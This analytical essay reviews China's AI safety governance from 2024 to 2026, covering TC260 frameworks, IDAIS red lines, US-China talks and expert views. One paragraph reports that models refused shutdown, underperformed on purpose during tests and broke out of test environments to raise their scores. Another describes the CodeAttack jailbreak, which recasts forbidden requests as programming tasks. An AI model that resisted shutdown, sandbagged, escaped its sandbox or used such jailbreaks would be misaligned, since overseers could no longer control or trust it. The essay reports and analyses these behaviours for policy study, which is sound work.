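The report's finding that top leaders showed little focus on safety soon needed revision. In July 2024, the Third Plenum called for AI oversight systems, treating the subject as a matter of national security and public safety alongside biological security and natural disasters. A party study guide added that safety must not be sacrificed for development, a clear shift in emphasis from Yin's essay. The plenum's decision did not specify what the oversight systems would do, and Concordia AI still considered this the central question for 2025.

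TC260 covered the risks more fully in its first AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024. The framework addressed biological and cyber misuse as well as loss of control, and recommended tracking AI safety incidents. TC260 released a second version on 15 September 2025 (Lin, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, 2025) and a third on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped draft the third version under the guidance of the national internet regulator.

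The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes well beyond the list of long-term risks in the February 2024 document. It describes models that refused to shut down, performed worse on purpose during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI may be starting to improve itself at a speed people cannot control. It also has chapters on countermeasures and a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

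Other parts of the framework fit the older priorities. TC260 makes innovation the "first priority", is still concerned about models that output illegal information, and includes foreign export controls among the risks to AI *anquan*. The framework is also voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called it a benchmark that regulators may follow.

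The national AI law made much less progress. The State Council listed it as "under preparation" in May 2024, but in July an official in the legislature indicated that lawmakers would proceed gradually and rely on existing rules where they could. In autumn 2025 China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law instead. *AI Safety in China #23* describes the clause as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter was still covering "expert draft AI Laws". The Spring report's description of the law as "forthcoming" now looks too optimistic.

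Senior leaders have continued to pay more attention to AI safety. President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, made his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. DigiChina cautions that it is still unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way that safety researchers do. *AI Safety in China #24* gives some reason for that caution, reporting that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that the government was considering the issue but had not made up its mind.

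### Company commitments

Companies also made more safety commitments in 2024. Zhipu AI signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May. In December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, agreed to domestic commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. They promised to advance research on frontier safety, but Concordia AI noted that the commitments had no timetable.

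In July 2025 the think tank CAICT and its partners published an expanded version that added the prevention of frontier risks. Wang (2025) reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* that CAICT planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. SemiAnalysis studied Chinese model releases and found that disclosure has remained poor. But there are some signs of change inside companies. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in AI agents. The account of DeepSeek's methods was more specific than the one DeepSeek had given of safety work on its V2 model.

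### The US-China dialogue

The director of the US AI Safety Institute took part in the Geneva meeting in May 2024. Concordia AI inferred that the two sides may have discussed catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The two presidents agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in November, but their governments did not hold another round of the dialogue. Concordia AI's later analysis, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. The freeze is the strongest evidence against the convergence that Concordia AI saw in spring 2024, or at least shows that any convergence was not enough to keep the two governments talking.

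The talks resumed after President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026. By September the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese version quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers simply to AI.

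*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November, before another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In 2024, Concordia AI had recommended similar cooperation on safety evaluations.

Neither China nor the United States has agreed to slow AI development. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed American AI leaders' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Trump also opposed new limits, and wrote before the September talks that China opposed them too.

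## What Chinese experts said in print and at the World AI Conference

According to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), Chinese media quickly translate what Western figures such as Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio say about governing AI, while English speakers seldom come across the views of Chinese experts. Concordia AI helps narrow this gap with a website of English translations, which it launched in 2023 as "Chinese Perspectives on AI" and later renamed "Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety".

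The site's first authors included Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who advises the government on AI governance. Concordia AI announced the site alongside its report of Zeng's speech to the UN Security Council, in which he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people. By April 2024 Concordia AI had added three policy experts to the site: Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance; Zhang Linghan, who led the second expert draft of an AI law; and Gao Qiqi.

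Concordia AI chose prominent people who had written about the risks of AI, so the site cannot show how common their views are. A different selection of translated documents, CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, includes a white paper from the think tank CAICT in which the top concerns are online information and network security.

### Xue Lan's case for global bottom lines

Concordia AI summarised an interview that Xue gave to the state-run magazine China Newsweek in March 2024, and two public discussions Xue took part in that month. Xue treated safety as one of two core elements of AI governance, and wanted governments to start with "bottom lines" that AI must not cross. Xue argued that countries have "obvious common interests" in preventing some outcomes, such as loss of control, so they could agree on global rules for these, as they have for civil aviation, and leave the risks of everyday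 use to national governments. Xue also wanted to ban military uses of AI and stop extremist groups from misusing it.

The argument from common interests is strongest for loss of control, because no government gains if an AI system escapes everyone's control. It is much weaker for military AI, where each power may gain by keeping weapons that its rivals give up. Xue also supports open-source development, which makes it harder to keep global and national rules separate. Once a developer releases a model's weights, people in any country can remove its safeguards, and a bottom line that binds only the developer will not stop them.

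### The red lines

Xue was also one of 24 experts who signed the best-known statement of such limits. IDAIS, the series of scientists' dialogues, held its second meeting in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, signed the resulting statement, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They proposed five red lines for AI systems:

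- copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help
- taking actions to "unduly increase" their power and influence
- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- conducting cyberattacks
- deceiving their creators

The first two red lines would need different tests. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says no system should "be able to" copy itself, so a model with that ability would cross the line even if it never used it. The line on power seeking prohibits actions, which testers would have to observe. A regulator would also need thresholds for "unduly" and "substantially" before applying them. The signatories recognised part of this problem, and asked for better ways to measure the red lines and for governments to register training runs above a certain size.

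Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, also signed. Neither had previously expressed major concerns about frontier risks. Their signatures did not commit their companies to anything, and Li signed in a personal capacity. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials were enthusiastic. Their enthusiasm did not commit them to any action.

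At Venice in September 2024, the group proposed that developers should have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggested that an international body could eventually verify how countries enforced this, and that countries could deny market access to those that broke the rules. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group wrote that some systems already showed a tendency to undermine their creators' control, which earlier statements had mostly treated as a future problem. The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports the participants' warning that groups with little technical skill might acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

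### How much to spend on safety

IDAIS also asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funds on safety and governance. Concordia AI found in its Spring 2024 report that a minimum had hardly been discussed in China before, and that several well-known people now supported one. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, gave figures between 10% and 20%. Zhang Hongjiang argued that 10% or 15% was modest for a technology that might cause human extinction, because makers of nuclear power equipment spent 95% of their research and development costs on safety.

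These proposals are further apart than they look. For every yuan spent on safety, a developer would have two left for other research if safety got a third of its budget, and nine if safety got 10%. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang both signed the IDAIS demand for a third but asked for much less when they spoke for themselves, so a joint statement is an unreliable guide to what each signatory would ask for. They may have thought the lower figure more realistic, or the group may have gone further than they would have alone.

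The percentages also depend on what counts as safety, a problem they share with Ant Group's figure for its ethics staff.

### Biosecurity and the party press

Concordia AI also reported that Chinese experts had written about AI and biosecurity for the first time, and gave three examples. Zhang Weiwen, who directs a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, said that China should train people to manage the risks of combining AI with synthetic biology. A researcher at a think tank under the State Council, China's cabinet, wrote about the dangers of language models and biological design tools. CAICT cited a UN report that mentioned chemical and biological risks, though a citation is weaker evidence of CAICT's own views. All three advise policymakers, but this is only a small start.

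The articles by Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, are stronger evidence of a debate inside the political system. Gao briefed President Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI in 2018. In late 2023 Gao wrote for two newspapers, one under the Central Party School, which trains officials, and the other under the party's Publicity Department. Gao warned that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity" and called for controllable and aligned AI. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces this concern to work that Gao co-wrote in 2021.

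Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, raised loss of control in a speech to members of China's top political advisory body. The speech also covered how to build AGI and what advantages China had in doing so. An engineer on a Central Military Commission committee called loss of control a possible existential risk in an article mainly about threats to political, military and economic security.

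### The forum of 5 July 2024

Concordia AI (2024) hosted a forum at the World AI Conference (WAIC) that brought many of these people together with foreign researchers and officials. The forum's themes were research, testing, guidance and international cooperation.

In the research session, Bengio described the shortcomings of current methods for reducing AI risks. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, then joined Shao Jing of Shanghai AI Lab, Yang Yaodong of Peking University and Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University on a panel. They agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe. Yang was especially worried about systems that copy and improve themselves. Song's main concern was that agents given a harmless goal might adopt dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power.

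There was good technical evidence that AI safety was an unsolved problem, although safety researchers have an interest in saying so. In March 2024, a team that included researchers from Shanghai AI Lab published CodeAttack, a method that rewrites a forbidden request as a programming task. It got past the safeguards of all eight models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, more than 80% of the time.

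Speakers on testing were also dissatisfied with their tools. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab said that researchers still had a limited understanding of the risks of large models. Chris Meserole, who ran the Frontier Model Forum, recommended measuring marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a web search. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's account of a toxin would add little risk by this measure, even if its answer looked alarming. Wei Kai of CAICT, which is itself an outside tester, made the plausible argument that outside testers provide a public good and reduce companies' costs.

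In the session on guidance, Zhang Linghan criticised risk-based regulation, in which rules become stricter as the expected danger rises. Zhang said China was instead following a "value-based" strategy that separates immediate risks from uncertain future ones and considers both short-term and long-term needs. Zhang also called China a "leading follower" that had to encourage AI development while setting reasonable legal responsibilities.

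The contrast with risk-based regulation seems overstated. The Chinese government called for testing "based on AI risk levels" in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and Zhang's own draft law would put extra duties on "critical" systems. Her point about uncertainty is more persuasive, because a regulator cannot easily assign a risk level to a capability that nobody has seen yet.

At the forum, Zhang said China's national AI law should be a "calling card" for its model of governance. By April 2026, the law was still unfinished, and her *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) presented rapid, targeted rules, rather than a single overarching law, as the distinctive feature of China's approach.

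Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a "45-degree law" in the closing speech. On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, equal progress in both produces a line at 45 degrees. Zhou's colleague Wang Yingchun described this as a ratio of roughly 1:1.

The 45-degree line is a memorable way to say that safety should keep up with capability, but it is hard to use as a rule. Capability and safety have no common unit, so anyone can change the angle by rescaling an axis. Even on an agreed scale, equal progress would not close an existing gap. Another panellist, Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported the IDAIS proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety, which would be easier to check.

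Speakers in the final session disagreed about how to cooperate. Zeng wanted the UN to create a central AI office. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, presented a framework convention, in which countries would first agree on broad principles and then negotiate detailed protocols. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought national leaders might find early agreement difficult, and argued for "safety in parallel" before "safety by agreement". Technical and policy experts in China and the United States would first discuss good practice, which could prepare the way for a deal between leaders.

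Sheehan's advice looks good in hindsight, because official talks between the two governments stopped for two years while scientists continued to meet. But parallel work does not let either country check what the other is doing. A government that suspects its rival of neglecting safety still has a reason to do the same, which is why the IDAIS scientists moved on to verification that September.

### The forums of 2025 and 2026

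Safety gained a more official place at WAIC in 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the conference's first plenary session on safety, organised by the China AI Safety and Development Association. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials. In the main forum, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the party's Politburo on AI that April, said that AI in charge of its own training might develop in ways humans could not predict or control. Zheng had not previously spoken publicly about frontier safety, so his warning was more informative than another from Bengio or Yao.

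Zhou also made the 45-degree law more specific in 2025 by proposing five levels of AGI with matching safety standards. That year, Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models against the warning signs and red lines in the risk framework it had written with Concordia AI.

Concordia AI hosted a forum again that year, and another in July 2026 on frontier and agentic AI. According to Concordia AI, the 2026 speakers included Bengio, Zhou and Xue, and the topics included open weights and AI systems that improve themselves. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that Xi attended the conference in person for the first time. Brian Tse told Sixth Tone that Chinese experts were now talking more about cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure, a concern IDAIS had also taken up in London.

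### Counting forums

Concordia AI also tried to measure how much attention WAIC gave to safety. It counted a forum as being about safety or governance if its name contained a keyword such as "safety", "governance", "law", "trustworthy" or "ethics". It counted 10 of 133 forums in 2023 (7.5%) and 15 of 107 in 2024 (14%).

One of the 15 forums was Concordia AI's own, but this conflict of interest barely affects the result, since removing that forum leaves 14 of 106, or 13.2%. The fall in the total number of forums had a larger effect, accounting for about two fifths of the rise in the share. If WAIC had held 133 forums again, 15 would have been 11.3% of them.

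Titles are also a rough guide to what people discuss. In 2024 WAIC became a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", which may have encouraged hosts to put "governance" in their titles. A count by title could include a session on copyright law and miss a robotics session that spent an hour on loss of control. Concordia AI found this problem at the Zhongguancun Forum in 2024, where two of the seven AI forums included some discussion of safety but none qualified. At WAIC in 2025 the count was 16, so the rise of 2024 did not continue, even though safety had moved onto the main stage.

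### Who gets quoted

Concordia AI's review of 2024 has a larger selection problem. Concordia AI says that the section on expert views focuses on people who expressed concern about frontier risks, and acknowledges that others see things differently. This focus is reasonable for learning what worried experts think, but it cannot show whether they are a majority or a small minority.

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected statements separately from Concordia AI and found similar concerns in both countries. They searched Chinese sources for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", prioritized senior academics and officials, and looked specifically for statements that acknowledged safety or security threats. They say their search was not systematic. Their agreement with Concordia AI therefore confirms that such statements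 exist, but gives little evidence of how common they are. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an "influential minority".

The two collections also share people, including Zeng, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Zeng, Yao and Xue appear again in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from the American nonprofit MIRI. Because their names overlap, the three collections are not independent evidence. A better test would record what every speaker at a conference such as WAIC said about frontier risks, if anything.

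### Whether the speakers mean it

Some observers suspect that Chinese statements about AI safety are meant mainly for foreigners. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a blogger dismisses a Chinese government guideline on AI as a "PR statement" that nobody in China was discussing. The same suspicion could apply to statements that Chinese scientists sign with Western colleagues.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which draws on the public remarks of three senior scientists, offers a good reply to the suspicion that such remarks are meant to deceive foreigners. Most of the remarks were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so they were very poorly suited to that purpose. The same reply applies to Gao's articles in party newspapers and Xue's interview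 with China Newsweek. It applies less well to the IDAIS statements and the WAIC forum, because foreigners were present.

Experts who speak to a Chinese audience may still be insincere. Logogram thinks that some may talk about AI risk to join a global class of far-sighted technologists, and that others avoid contradicting the party. How they use their resources is better evidence of their sincerity. Zhou runs a laboratory that produces much of China's best work on dangerous capabilities. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, has written about superhuman machines since 2015 and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but Logogram notes that the academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

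### Experts who disagree

Huang later argued for stronger defences rather than slower development, a position somewhat different from the pause letter's. In 2022 Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons, a view at odds with the later red lines. Zhang was more worried about deepfake fraud, but did think that people had already lost control of neural networks, because even rudimentary ones behaved in ways their makers could not explain or reliably prevent.

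Dong Ting, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, rejects the kind of global framework that Xue and IDAIS want. In an essay that the Inquirer in the Philippines ran as *AI's greatest risk*, Dong calls a unified approach to AI risk "neither achievable nor necessary" and would let different systems of governance compete and learn from each other. Dong also warns the public against being "paralyzed by doomsday prophecies". Competition between systems could work well where countries can correct their mistakes, but it is much less suitable for loss of control, where one country's failed experiment could harm all the others.

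Zhu, whom Concordia AI lists among the experts warning about AGI, disputes the focus on large language models that most of the debate takes for granted. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025) reports Zhu's view that China should not follow this American focus, and should also explore approaches that model human cognition and need less data. If Zhu is right, some of the alignment research that Concordia AI counts may not apply to the systems that eventually matter most.
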